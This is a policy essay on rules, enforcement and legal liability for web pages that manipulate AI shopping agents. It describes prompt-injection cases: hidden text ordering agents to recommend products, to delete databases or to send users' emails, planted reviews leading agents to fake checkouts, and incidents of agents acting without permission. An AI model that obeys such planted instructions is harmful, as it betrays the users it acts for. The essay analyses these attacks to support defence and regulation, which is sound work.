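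Bing's rules can also protect users of agents that Microsoft didn't build. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* notes that the guidelines now mention results from Bing's grounding API, which supplies search results for AI systems to base their answers on. If Microsoft delists the jacket shop, agents that search through this API should stop finding it too.

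### Sharing lists of harmful sites

A reputation list records web addresses or whole domains that someone considers harmful. An agent's software can check each address against the list before opening it, and block listed pages or treat them with more suspicion. This works however the agent found the address, provided its developer uses the list.

Unit 42 published 16 web addresses from its cases. It also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use one another's discoveries to protect their customers. Such sharing partly solves the problem of each company seeing only some of the attacks. Forcepoint protects its own customers by blocking the ten sites it found.

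Unit 42 also listed three payment links, two on Stripe and one on PayPal, which may be more useful than the web addresses. A scammer can copy a page to a new domain in minutes but usually needs longer to open a new payment account. Blocking the account also protects agents on every site that uses it.

The lists mix serious threats with jokes and protests. One entry on Unit 42's list is an article about accessibility settings that contains a hidden request for AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates this as low severity, but its list of addresses doesn't include the ratings. A developer who blocked every address on the list would keep users from reading the article.

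One site on Sewani's list has a hidden notice claiming that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. The notice tells AI systems to write a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes this as a denial-of-service attack, but the site's owner may see it as a way to protect the page from AI companies.

Severity ratings can mislead as well, because they may measure what the page's author wanted rather than what is likely to happen. Unit 42 gives its highest rating to a hidden line telling agents to delete their database, because a successful attack would do great damage. Google found similar commands and thought they would probably fail.

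Lists can also cover too much of the web. Two of the sites on Unit 42's list belong to different customers of the same hosting service and share a parent domain. Unit 42 lists each site's own address, but a system that scored the parent domain would also penalise the service's other customers.

A more useful entry would give the exact page, the reason for listing it, a stored copy as evidence and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the list would keep blocking pages after they became safe. When Khodayari and colleagues checked injections in the main content of pages in January 2026, about a third had gone, in some cases because a job advertisement or other listing had expired.

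### When a visitor wrote the harmful text

In Khodayari and colleagues' count, site operators wrote most of the injections, but many of the affected sites were hosting text by someone else.

| Who wrote the injection | Share of injections | Hosts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 80.6% | 179 |
| Someone who posted a listing, such as a job advertisement | 17.6% | 25 |
| Visitor who posted a comment or similar text | 1.8% | 81 |

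If a search engine penalised all 285 hosts, it would penalise 106 of them, or 37 per cent, for text that their operators hadn't written. Visitors' comments look like a minor problem if one counts injections instead of hosts, because a site operator can put the same text on thousands of pages.

Google acknowledges that site owners often don't know about spam that visitors post, but it still treats such posts as a violation and advises owners on preventing them. It also generally presumes that each page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. A planted review therefore benefits from a marketplace's good pages, and bad reviews could in turn damage the marketplace's standing.

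Platforms have some advantages over a company that scans the whole web. They can check a review before publishing it, they know what else the account has posted, and they can remove one review without affecting the rest of the page. Attacks may also make up a larger share of the content they check. Suppose a marketplace receives a million reviews a month and one in 10,000 contains an injection. The hypothetical filter from the earlier example would catch 90 of the 100 injections and wrongly flag about 100 honest reviews. Nearly half of the flagged reviews would be malicious, and one person could check them all in two days.

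A platform could reasonably have a duty to remove invisible text from posts, check new posts for known injections, and act promptly when someone reports one. The 25 hosts with affected listings had an average of 85 injections each, so they could have found and removed many at once by searching their own databases.

Requiring platforms to keep out every planted recommendation would be less reasonable, because comments like those Zhang and colleagues tested can pass for real ones. A platform penalised for every fake it missed would probably delete many honest recommendations to be safe.

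Search engines could notify the platform first and penalise it only if it didn't respond. This would also protect shops from sabotage. If an injection in a review were enough to get the jacket shop delisted, a rival could post one and then report it.

### Cheap domains and other routes to a page

Penalising a domain works best against a business that can't easily move to another one. The jacket shop would lose returning customers, links from other sites and perhaps years of good rankings if it moved, but a scammer may lose almost nothing. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found asked agents for $3, so if a new domain costs $12, four payments would cover a replacement.

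Agents could distrust new domains, but this would hurt honest shops that have just opened. Scammers could also get around it by buying an expired domain that once had a good reputation. Google's policies forbid exploiting expired domains in this way. They also forbid setting up new sites to continue breaking the rules, and Google can respond by removing more of a site from its results. But to apply this to a new domain, Google has to recognise that the same person is behind it.

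Search penalties are more useful when scammers depend on search traffic. Zscaler found that the people behind both scams it examined first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them. Demoting the sites would have cut off that traffic even if the pages stayed online, but it wouldn't have protected agents that reached them some other way.

| How the text reaches the agent | Penalty in Google's results | Reputation list that the agent checks | Removal by the host platform |
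|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds the shop through Google | Helps | Helps if the shop is listed | Not available if the shop runs its own site |
| Agent uses a search engine with its own index | No effect | Helps if the shop is listed | Not available if the shop runs its own site |
| User gives the agent a link from an email | No effect | Helps if the shop is listed | Not available if the shop runs its own site |
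| Agent reads a planted comment on a forum | Would also hide honest comments | Would also block honest comments | Helps |
| User clicks a "Summarize with AI" button | No effect on the button | May not check the message the button fills in | Usually not available |

A search company could demote sites that carry "Summarize with AI" buttons, but users already on those sites could still click them.

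### How a penalised site can appeal

If one of Google's reviewers penalises a site, the owner can normally see a notice in Search Console, Google's service for site operators. The owner can then fix the problem or ask Google to reconsider, but in both cases Google judges whether its own decision was right.

Owners have fewer options when an automated system lowers their ranking. A shop that lost half its visitors on 25 June might suspect the spam update, but it may have no individual decision to challenge and no way to learn which page caused the drop. Google prefers automated enforcement, with human review when needed. In the invented example, acting on the model's findings without human review would penalise 2,500 clean pages, compared with 25 with human review.

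Google already offers a better process under one of its policies. The site reputation policy covers outside content that uses a well-known site's standing to rank higher, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. Under this policy, Google promises sites in the European Economic Area quick answers and more detailed reasons, and they can take a dispute to an outside body. Pages that break the policy may also receive a penalty in results outside the area but not inside it. The shop in the jacket example might not benefit, because its offence would fall under a different policy.

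For an appeal over AI manipulation to be fair, the site's owner would need to see the passage that caused the penalty and a copy of the page as the inspector saw it. An honest shop could then show that a customer wrote the text, or that the white lettering was a design mistake. Google could disclose this evidence and still keep its detection methods secret, if it worries that detailed reasons would teach spammers how to avoid detection.

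Appeals are even harder when companies share reputation lists. If ten security products have copied an entry, the site's owner may have to persuade ten companies to remove it, and may never discover that some of them use it. The company that first listed the site could send corrections to the others if its entry included an identifier and they kept it.

### When a search company judges content that competes with its own answers

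Google's AI answers compete with the pages they summarise, and Google also decides which publishers have tried to manipulate those answers. A publisher might hide instructions telling AI systems not to summarise its articles in order to protect its income, but Google could treat them as an attempt to manipulate a generative AI response. If Google penalised the publisher, it could lose visitors from ordinary search as well.

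Google's own study shows how its interests might affect such judgments. The study classed one site's guidance to AI systems as benign on the grounds that the text didn't try to prevent a summary. Publishers who lose readers to AI summaries would probably not use that test. But the study put attempts to deter AI systems in a separate category from malicious text, and none of these sources shows Google penalising a publisher for a simple refusal.

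There are also good reasons for a search company to do this work. It already collects the pages, has experience with spam, and will lose users if its answers recommend bad products. Google's policies also apply to results from its own properties. An outside body would need years to build comparable systems, and would still depend on search companies to change the rankings.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Google applies its rules fairly, because the same policies forbid automated queries to Google Search without permission. Comparing the rankings of publishers that resist AI summaries with those of publishers that allow them would take thousands of searches. Google could let independent researchers run such tests. It could also publish how many sites it penalises for manipulating AI responses, how many of those were trying to keep AI systems away, and how often appeals succeed.

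## Giving the rules legal force and assigning liability

A search company can make the jacket shop harder to find, but it can't fine the shop or make it repay a customer. Courts and regulators can do both, and they can already apply laws against fraud, hacking and misleading advertising. These laws cover some ways of steering an agent and miss others, mostly because their drafters had people in mind.

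### Fraud on a machine

English law already deals with part of this problem. Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or expose someone to a loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the person must know that it is or might be. Under subsection (5), a person can make a representation to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no human is involved.

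The explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act* give the example of someone entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought a provision on false statements to machines unnecessary, even though it was unclear whether anyone could legally make a representation to a machine. The drafters included the provision anyway and kept its wording general. They thought it artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software received it.

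An AI agent reading a web page seems to fit this wording easily. If the jacket shop invents an endorsement by mountain guides, or shows agents a false delivery charge, it makes a false statement to a system that responds to communications. According to the notes, posting a statement on a website can count as making a representation. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that an agent believed the shop or that a customer lost money, because the offence depends on what the shop knew and intended.

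The prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty. The notes describe a test from a 1982 case, but the courts have since replaced that test. A jury now decides what the defendant knew or believed, and then whether ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest. A shop owner can't avoid conviction by claiming that everyone in his trade writes for agents this way.

Hidden instructions are harder to prosecute because the Act covers only representations about facts, the law or someone's state of mind, and an order to recommend the jacket doesn't state any of these. But the Act also covers implied representations, so a prosecutor could argue that the text falsely implies it comes from the agent's user or developer. This argument would be more convincing if the text imitated a developer's message than if it openly addressed any AI system reading the page.

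Hidden text often consists of false facts, though. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* cites a study of nearly 200,000 CVs, about 1 per cent of which contained hidden injections. More than 90 per cent of these injections added false information, such as skills or past jobs, and gave the screening software no instructions. If sellers behave like these applicants, much of their hidden text would be the kind that fraud law covers best.

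### When a web page counts as hacking

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something in order to get access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, having a computer output data counts as getting access to it.

Suppose a page tells an agent to copy its user's emails into a form. The page's author causes the agent's computer to output data that the author has no right to see, so the offence fits this case well. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the author wanted the data for a serious offence such as fraud.

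Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, block access to data or make data less reliable. The person must intend one of these effects or be reckless about causing it, and even temporary impairment counts. A hidden command that made an agent delete files would qualify. Section 3 might also apply to publishers who try to make AI readers produce random numbers, although many of them are only trying to protect their work. The maximum sentence is ten years.

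Much depends on consent, because an agent requests the page that contains the harmful text. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) is a possible analogy. Mr Lennon used a program to send about half a million emails to a company. The court agreed that the owner of a computer that can receive email normally consents to receiving it, but SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks* reports the court's view that this implied consent "is not without limits".

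A user who sends an agent to browse similarly consents to receiving ordinary page text, including a shop's praise for its own jacket, but probably not text written to take over the agent. The analogy is imperfect because Lennon sent emails that nobody had requested, and the court applied an earlier version of section 3.

If hidden text only makes the agent prefer one jacket, no private data leaves the computer. A prosecutor would have to argue that the biased recommendation makes the agent's data less reliable, which is a much weaker case.

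The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits less well because most of its offences depend on access, the issue that also decided the appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, explains the difficulty using a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*. The court asked whether a person had passed through a closed "gate" into a part of a computer that was off limits. An attacker who plants an injection stays on his own page, and the agent opens the user's email with its own permission, so neither has clearly passed through a closed gate.

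Another part of that Act covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage. Khanna questions whether ordinary sentences fall into any of these categories, and whether the attacker causes the transmission when the agent decides what to do. The word "information" seems broad enough to include a sentence. But the Act defines damage as harm to data or systems, so this offence fits cases where an agent deletes files better than cases where it makes a bad purchase.

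Legal scholars also disagree about whether users who manipulate a model directly are hacking it. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who deliberately bypasses a model's restrictions gains unauthorised access, much as an attacker does through SQL injection. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this "a stretch", because the user bypasses no code and only asks questions that the model answers.

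Kilovaty acknowledges that a court might protect a restriction only if it is a real barrier rather than a speed bump. Someone who plants an injection on a web page could also use this objection, arguing that there was no barrier to break because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

Khanna would amend the Act to cover cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's goals. The amendment would cover the theft of emails, but it might also cover a publisher's request that AI systems stop reading, since that also diverts the agent from its task. Legislators could exclude such requests by requiring an intention to take data or money, or to cause damage.

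A company whose agent reveals confidential documents may have a better claim under US trade secret law. Bush and Gray explain that a way of getting a secret can be improper even if it breaks no other law. In 1970, a court applied this principle to photographers who took pictures of a company's unfinished chemical plant from public airspace. Bush and Gray mainly discuss people who trick an AI system into revealing its own instructions, but a web page that tricked an agent into revealing a company's plans would raise the same issue.

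### Whether consumer law protects people who shop through agents

The test in consumer law is usually whether something would mislead a person. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids false or deceptive information that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar test. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.

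White text on a white background doesn't mislead anyone who looks at the page, but a regulator could argue that it still misleads a user who relies on her agent's summary. This argument is persuasive if she reads the summary and approves the purchase, but less so if the agent buys by itself, since she never makes a decision about that particular product.

Regulators can avoid this problem for fake customer reviews, because EU and UK law ban them outright, without requiring proof of how they would affect an average consumer. An FTC rule has banned them in the US since October 2024. The jacket shop would therefore break the law by writing its own customer reviews, even if it expected only agents to read them.

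The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. It has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A user can't reasonably avoid injury from text she can't see. A small loss to each of many people can also count as substantial, which would help the FTC act against manipulation that adds a few pounds to each purchase.

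Another rule may apply to shops that charge agents more. EU law requires online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making, but it isn't clear whether charging all agents £10 more counts as personalising the price.

The table gives an interpretation of how well these laws fit, assuming the necessary knowledge or intent can be proved. It does not summarize court decisions.

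| What the jacket shop's page does | UK fraud law | UK computer misuse law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells agents to send it their users' emails | Arguable | Good fit | Arguable |
| Secretly orders agents to recommend the jacket | Arguable | Weak fit | Arguable |
| Shows everyone an invented endorsement | Good fit | No fit | Good fit |
| Includes customer reviews that the shop wrote | Good fit | No fit | Good fit |
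| Charges agents more without saying so | Weak fit | No fit | Arguable |
| Praises the jacket in slanted but accurate language | No fit | No fit | Usually no fit |

Bush and Gray's survey of cases includes none in which a web page misled a shopper's agent. The closest is a May 2026 decision by a Brazilian labour court. Two lawyers had used white text in a petition to instruct the court's AI tool to respond to the petition only superficially. The tool detected and blocked the text, but the court still fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), or 10 per cent of the value of the case.

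The court held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted the text, whether or not it worked. A rule like this is much easier to enforce than one that requires proof of harm. However, lawyers owe courts special duties that a shop doesn't owe its customers' agents.

A US case, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, produced no ruling on the question. OpenEvidence, a medical information company, claimed that its rival Doximity had used prompt injection to get OpenEvidence's AI system to reveal trade secrets. Doximity answered that the information couldn't be secret if anyone could get it by asking. OpenEvidence dropped the trade secret claim and relied on other claims, and the case is on hold while the companies try mediation.

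### Duties on developers and platforms

Regulators may find it easier to deal with the companies that build agents than with every site that tries to mislead those agents. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It specifically mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which fits indirect prompt injection quite well.

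But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, not ordinary shopping. Article 15 would therefore cover an agent that screens job applications but usually not one that buys jackets. The EU has also postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

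Other EU laws may apply to a shopping agent sooner. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among several that overlap, depending on what an agent does and who uses it. The GDPR already requires companies that handle personal data to keep it secure.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products, including browsers. Since September 2026, makers of these products have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and the main security duties start in December 2027. Regulators will have to decide whether a model's tendency to follow instructions in a web page's text counts as such a weakness.

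Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It applies to a large marketplace but not to a shop that sells only its own products, and it exempts small companies. If a marketplace designed its pages to mislead agents, a regulator could argue that it was manipulating the agents' users. But Article 25 doesn't apply where the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already does, and those laws would cover many shopping cases.

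Article 25 also concerns the platform's own design, so it doesn't cover an injection that a visitor puts in a review. The Digital Services Act generally protects a platform from liability for illegal content of this kind until the platform knows about it, then requires the platform to act promptly. A marketplace therefore has a strong legal reason to respond to reports, but less reason to look for injections itself.

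The European Commission could address some of these gaps in the Digital Fairness Act, its planned law on manipulative design and other online consumer problems. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on the text, so the Act creates no duties yet. A single sentence in the Act confirming that a trader can mislead a consumer through her agent would settle much of the uncertainty about hidden text.

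The UK is also at an early stage. On 12 October 2026, the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the measures placed "no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and more detailed rules will follow.

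A separate reform might help people who inspect websites. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government plans to update the Computer Misuse Act. Security researchers have long complained that they risk prosecution for legitimate work, and campaigners want a legal defence for them. This defence could also protect inspectors who covertly access a dishonest shop's systems while testing it.

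### How voluntary guidance could become a legal standard

Most official advice on agents is voluntary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which cyber security agencies from the UK, the US and partner countries published in May, lists prompt injection among the risks that agents inherit from language models. Guidance quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency.

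The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants a person to be accountable for each agent's deployment, access, safeguards and consequences, according to DIGIT. Organisations should also decide in advance who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission, the NCSC published interim advice on human oversight, limited access and running agents in isolated environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC is still working on formal guidance.

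The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has told businesses that they are responsible for agents that deal with their customers, much as they are for employees. This would apply to the jacket shop's own sales agent, but it doesn't cover how the shop should treat a customer's agent.

In a voluntary framework for agents published in January 2026, Singapore asked organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls, and help users understand their own responsibilities. That same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on securing agents. NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February, but it can't require developers to follow the resulting standards.

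Voluntary guidance can still affect a court case or an investigation by showing what a careful company would have done. Bush and Gray report that regulators and insurers increasingly treat NIST's existing framework for AI risks as the baseline for reasonable conduct.

In 2003 the FTC also reached a settlement with Guess, a clothing company that had failed to protect its customers' information against well-known attacks such as SQL injection. Khanna suggests that developers may have a similar duty to protect users against prompt injection. But a known fix could prevent most SQL injection, while no complete fix exists for prompt injection. A fair duty would therefore require developers to limit the damage from attacks rather than block every one.

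### Who pays for a fraudulent payment

Suppose a large, honest outdoor shop lets customers post reviews. A scammer posts one that leads some agents to pay for a £95 jacket on a fake copy of the shop's checkout. Each user loses £95 and nobody can find the scammer.

Franklin and colleagues call the uncertainty about who should pay in such cases an "Accountability Gap". They also suggest that the law distinguish active traps from content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. The review is an active trap, while the shop's returns notice belongs in the second category because some agents can't read text inside a picture.

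The user is in a weak position under current law. In the EU, the shop is probably protected from liability for a review it didn't write until it learns about the review. English negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses unless the other party had taken on responsibility for them. The user has a stronger argument against the developer, which supplied an agent to shop for her, but the developer's terms may limit what it owes. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for stolen money.

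The user's bank or card company might refund her, but under payment rules, refunds often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. She authorised her agent to buy a jacket but not to pay a scammer, and it isn't clear how a bank would treat this.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the gap is. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* argues that existing contract and negligence law is flexible enough for many harms from AI, and that the usual question will be which company in the chain is liable. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, think existing law gives only partial guidance because nobody can trace an agent's action to a single click or command. Penningtons Manches Cooper's view fits a shopper with a £95 loss less well than it fits companies that can negotiate contracts.

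Legislators could choose among four rules, each of which would change what the parties do.

| Who bears the loss | User | Agent developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Checks every payment, or stops letting the agent pay | Adds protection only if it attracts customers | Has little reason to act |
| Agent developer | May approve payments less carefully | Checks who receives each payment, and may avoid unfamiliar shops | Has little reason to act |
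| Site operator | May approve payments less carefully | Has little reason to act | Filters reviews, removes them or refuses agents |
| Whoever was at fault | Pays attention to clear warnings | Takes reasonable precautions and keeps records | Takes reasonable precautions and keeps records |

Invented figures help compare them. Suppose the scam would succeed 1,000 times a year, costing £95,000. The developer could check that each payment goes to the right shop, which would cost £20,000 a year and stop 80 per cent of the losses. The shop could filter its reviews for £10,000 a year and stop 60 per cent. If the precautions work independently, using both would stop 92 per cent.

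| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £95,000 | £95,000 |
| Review filter only | £10,000 | £38,000 | £48,000 |
| Payment check only | £20,000 | £19,000 | £39,000 |
| Both | £30,000 | £7,600 | £37,600 |

If users bear the loss, neither company saves money by acting, and the total stays at £95,000 unless users protect themselves. If the shop bears it, the shop adds the filter and the total falls to £48,000. If the developer bears it, the developer adds the check and the total falls to £39,000.

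A rule based on fault gives both companies a reason to act. If the developer already checks payments, a filter would stop £11,400 of the remaining £19,000 in losses. Without a filter, the shop would be liable for that £11,400, so it does better to spend £10,000 on one. The developer has the same incentive because it would be liable for £30,400 without its check.

This produces the lowest total, but it is only £1,400 lower than when the developer bears the loss, and disputes about fault could easily cost more than that. Users also bear the £7,600 in losses that neither precaution prevents, because neither company was careless in those cases. Even when one was careless, a user who has lost £95 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to find out which.

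A combined rule would work better. The developer would refund the user promptly, unless she had ignored a clear warning, and could then recover money from a shop that hadn't taken reasonable precautions. Both companies would still have a reason to take precautions, and users would no longer bear the remaining losses. UK banks already do something similar for many fraudulent transfers, refunding the victim first and then splitting the cost between the sending and receiving banks.

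The combined rule would also be fair to small shops. If a shop's reviews caused £500 of losses a year, the shop wouldn't be at fault for going without a £10,000 filter, because that would not be a reasonable precaution. Automatic liability for site operators might lead the same shop to remove its reviews or refuse all agents.

To recover money from the shop, the developer would have to show that the agent had read the review before paying. Tang and Saadé recommend keeping records of where an agent got its information, what its user had authorised and the circumstances in which it acted. The developer would keep most of these records, so a fair rule would also let the shop see them.

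Developers can reasonably object to refunding losses that other companies could have prevented. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides responsibility for safeguards among several groups, including third parties such as merchants. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost, but the invented figures support the idea that merchants should provide some safeguards too. If filtering reviews were instead much more effective than checking payments, the shop might be the better party to pay refunds first.

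### Whether legislators should wait

Opponents of early regulation can argue that it will often be impossible to prove what misled an agent. This is a strong objection to a rule that punishes a site only after someone proves that it caused a loss, but a weaker one to a refund rule, because the user only has to show that her money went to the wrong place. Legislators could also punish the publication of a harmful instruction, as the Brazilian court did, without requiring proof that it worked.

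But a refund rule won't help the user whose agent bought the £95 jacket when a similar one cost £70. She got a real jacket from a real shop, within her budget, and the payment went to the right place. To get compensation, she would have to prove both that the page manipulated the agent and that the agent would otherwise have chosen the cheaper jacket. Penalties for dishonest pages are probably more useful here.

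Foreign attackers can also be hard to prosecute. The Computer Misuse Act can apply to someone abroad if the target computer is in the UK, but an agent may run in a foreign data centre and read emails stored in another country. An attacker abroad who stole a UK resident's emails through such an agent might have no sufficient link to the UK. Parliament could make the victim's UK residence count as a link, but police would still have to find the attacker and persuade another country to cooperate.

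A regulator can enforce duties on any developer, platform or payment company that does business in its country, even if nobody catches the attacker. These duties would reduce the damage, but they would also make honest companies pay for other people's crimes. That is easier to justify when the company can prevent the loss cheaply.

Laws can also become outdated quickly. A ban on white text would miss text hidden by a style rule, and a ban on hidden instructions would miss slanted descriptions. The Fraud Act avoided this by describing the wrong in general terms, so a provision written with chip-and-PIN machines in mind can plausibly cover AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits less well because much of it depends on how someone gets into a computer.

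General wording may leave an honest shop unsure what it is allowed to write. Regulators could address this with examples in guidance, which they can revise much faster than legislators can amend a statute. The NCSC published its interim advice while it was still working on the formal version.

The best argument for waiting to legislate is that courts can adapt existing law as cases arise. But few cases may arise, since people rarely sue over £95 and companies can settle before a judge rules. A consumer regulator could act first, without new legislation. It could announce that it considers a consumer misled when a trader misleads their AI agent, and bring a case against a shop that showed agents false claims it hid from people. If the court disagreed, legislators would know from the ruling which wording to change.

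## Choosing who sets a rule, and what earlier web rules show

A regulator that brought a test case against the jacket shop would be one of several rule-makers. Google and Microsoft already forbid sites to manipulate their AI answers, Chrome limits what its own agent can do, and W3C groups are drafting labels. None of them has authority over the others, so the shop may face conflicting rules. Anyone deciding whose rule to support needs a way to compare the rule-makers.

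### Six tests for a rule-setter

| Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of attacks | Do these people see how manipulative pages affect agents? |
| Reach | How many of the agents and sites would their rule cover? |
| Power to enforce | Can they make cheating cost the shop more than it gains? |
| Freedom from conflicts of interest | Would they earn more from a weak or slanted rule? |
| Accountability | Can the people affected see the rule, object to it and appeal? |
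| Speed | How soon could they write the rule, and change it when attackers adapt? |

It is hard to do well on all six. A company that runs an agent sees many attacks on the agent but also has a product to protect. A public consultation lets small shops object to a rule but can take months, and attackers may have changed their methods by then.

Earlier rules for the web and email show which of these tests matter most in practice.

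| Earlier rule | Who wrote it | Who enforced it | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track, a request not to track the user | A W3C working group | Nobody | The few sites that complied |
| Global Privacy Control, a request not to sell or share the user's data | Academics, publishers, small browser makers and consumer groups | Regulators in California and some other states | Sites that sell or share data |
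| Email authentication, a check on who sent a message | Email companies and engineers, partly through the IETF | Large mailbox providers | Businesses that send bulk email |
| Web encryption | The IETF wrote the standard, and browser makers decided when to warn users | Browser makers | Site operators, and later the sponsors of free certificates |
| Oversight of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites | Browser makers and the authorities | Browser makers | Authorities that lost their place, and their customers |

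### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

When a user switched on Do Not Track, the browser added a short line to every request asking the site not to track them. W3C's Do Not Track working group started in 2011, and all the major browsers came to support the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

The weakness was that sites didn't have to act on the signal. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the group's final specification, defines the signal but not what a site must do when it receives one. A companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), sets out practices to which a site "may claim adherence", so a site that made no such claim broke no rule. California required many sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could comply by disclosing that they ignored it.

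Most sites ignored Do Not Track. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named Twitter, Pinterest and Medium among the few companies that honoured it. Many publishers depended on advertising, and the University of Oxford (2020) describes an outright ban on tracking as devastating for their business. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the advertising industry, left the talks on the standard in 2013.

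The members also argued about the default setting. Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that a setting users hadn't chosen didn't express the users' wishes. The final specification matched the advertisers' position on this point and required general-purpose browsers to leave the signal off until the user turned it on.

In January 2019, Jia (2019) announced that W3C had closed the group because adoption had not gone ahead. Apple removed the signal from Safari the next month. By then the signal could harm privacy, since trackers could use it to help recognise a particular browser.

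Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way. The browser adds a line to each request, this time asking the site not to sell or share the user's data. Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed it in 2020. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), they worked with newspapers, smaller browser makers such as Brave and Mozilla, and consumer groups.

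The main difference is legal. Under California's rules, a business "shall treat the opt-out preference signal as a valid request", as quoted in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). By November 2025, businesses also had to respect the signal in Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey.

California has penalised companies that didn't honour opt-outs. Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022, and Healthline paid $1.55 million in 2025. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, the largest settlement under the state's privacy law at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026).

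Compliance with Global Privacy Control is still poor. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) visited 11,708 sites at three points in time for *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They looked at sites that appeared to sell or share data and kept at least one of four standard records of a visitor's choice.

| Date | Sites checked | Sites that fully recorded the opt-out |
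|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |

A newer webXray audit of 7,634 popular sites in March 2026, reported by PPC Land, found that 55 per cent set advertising cookies despite the signal. But a cookie doesn't prove that a site sold anyone's data, and webXray markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out.

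Few users have sent the signal either. Sourcepoint, which sells consent software, says this is partly because the makers of Chrome, Safari and Edge chose not to support it. California has responded with a second law. From 1 January 2027, every browser must let users send an opt-out signal, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *California's Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Is Coming* (2026). Digital Policy Alert notes that browser makers won't be liable if a site ignores the signal, so each company is responsible only for its own compliance.

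The law's definition of a browser may also cover some agents. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* quotes it as an interactive application that consumers use to "locate, access, and navigate internet websites". An agent that shops on the web could arguably fit this description, and its developer would then have to offer the signal too.

The comparison works well for a rule that inspectors can test from outside. They can send the privacy signal and watch what a site does, much as they could visit the jacket shop once as an agent and once as a person. But the signal is always the same request, while enforcing a ban on deceiving agents requires someone to judge what a page claims. California can also fine Disney much more easily than it can track down a scammer who takes $3 from each agent.

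### Email authentication

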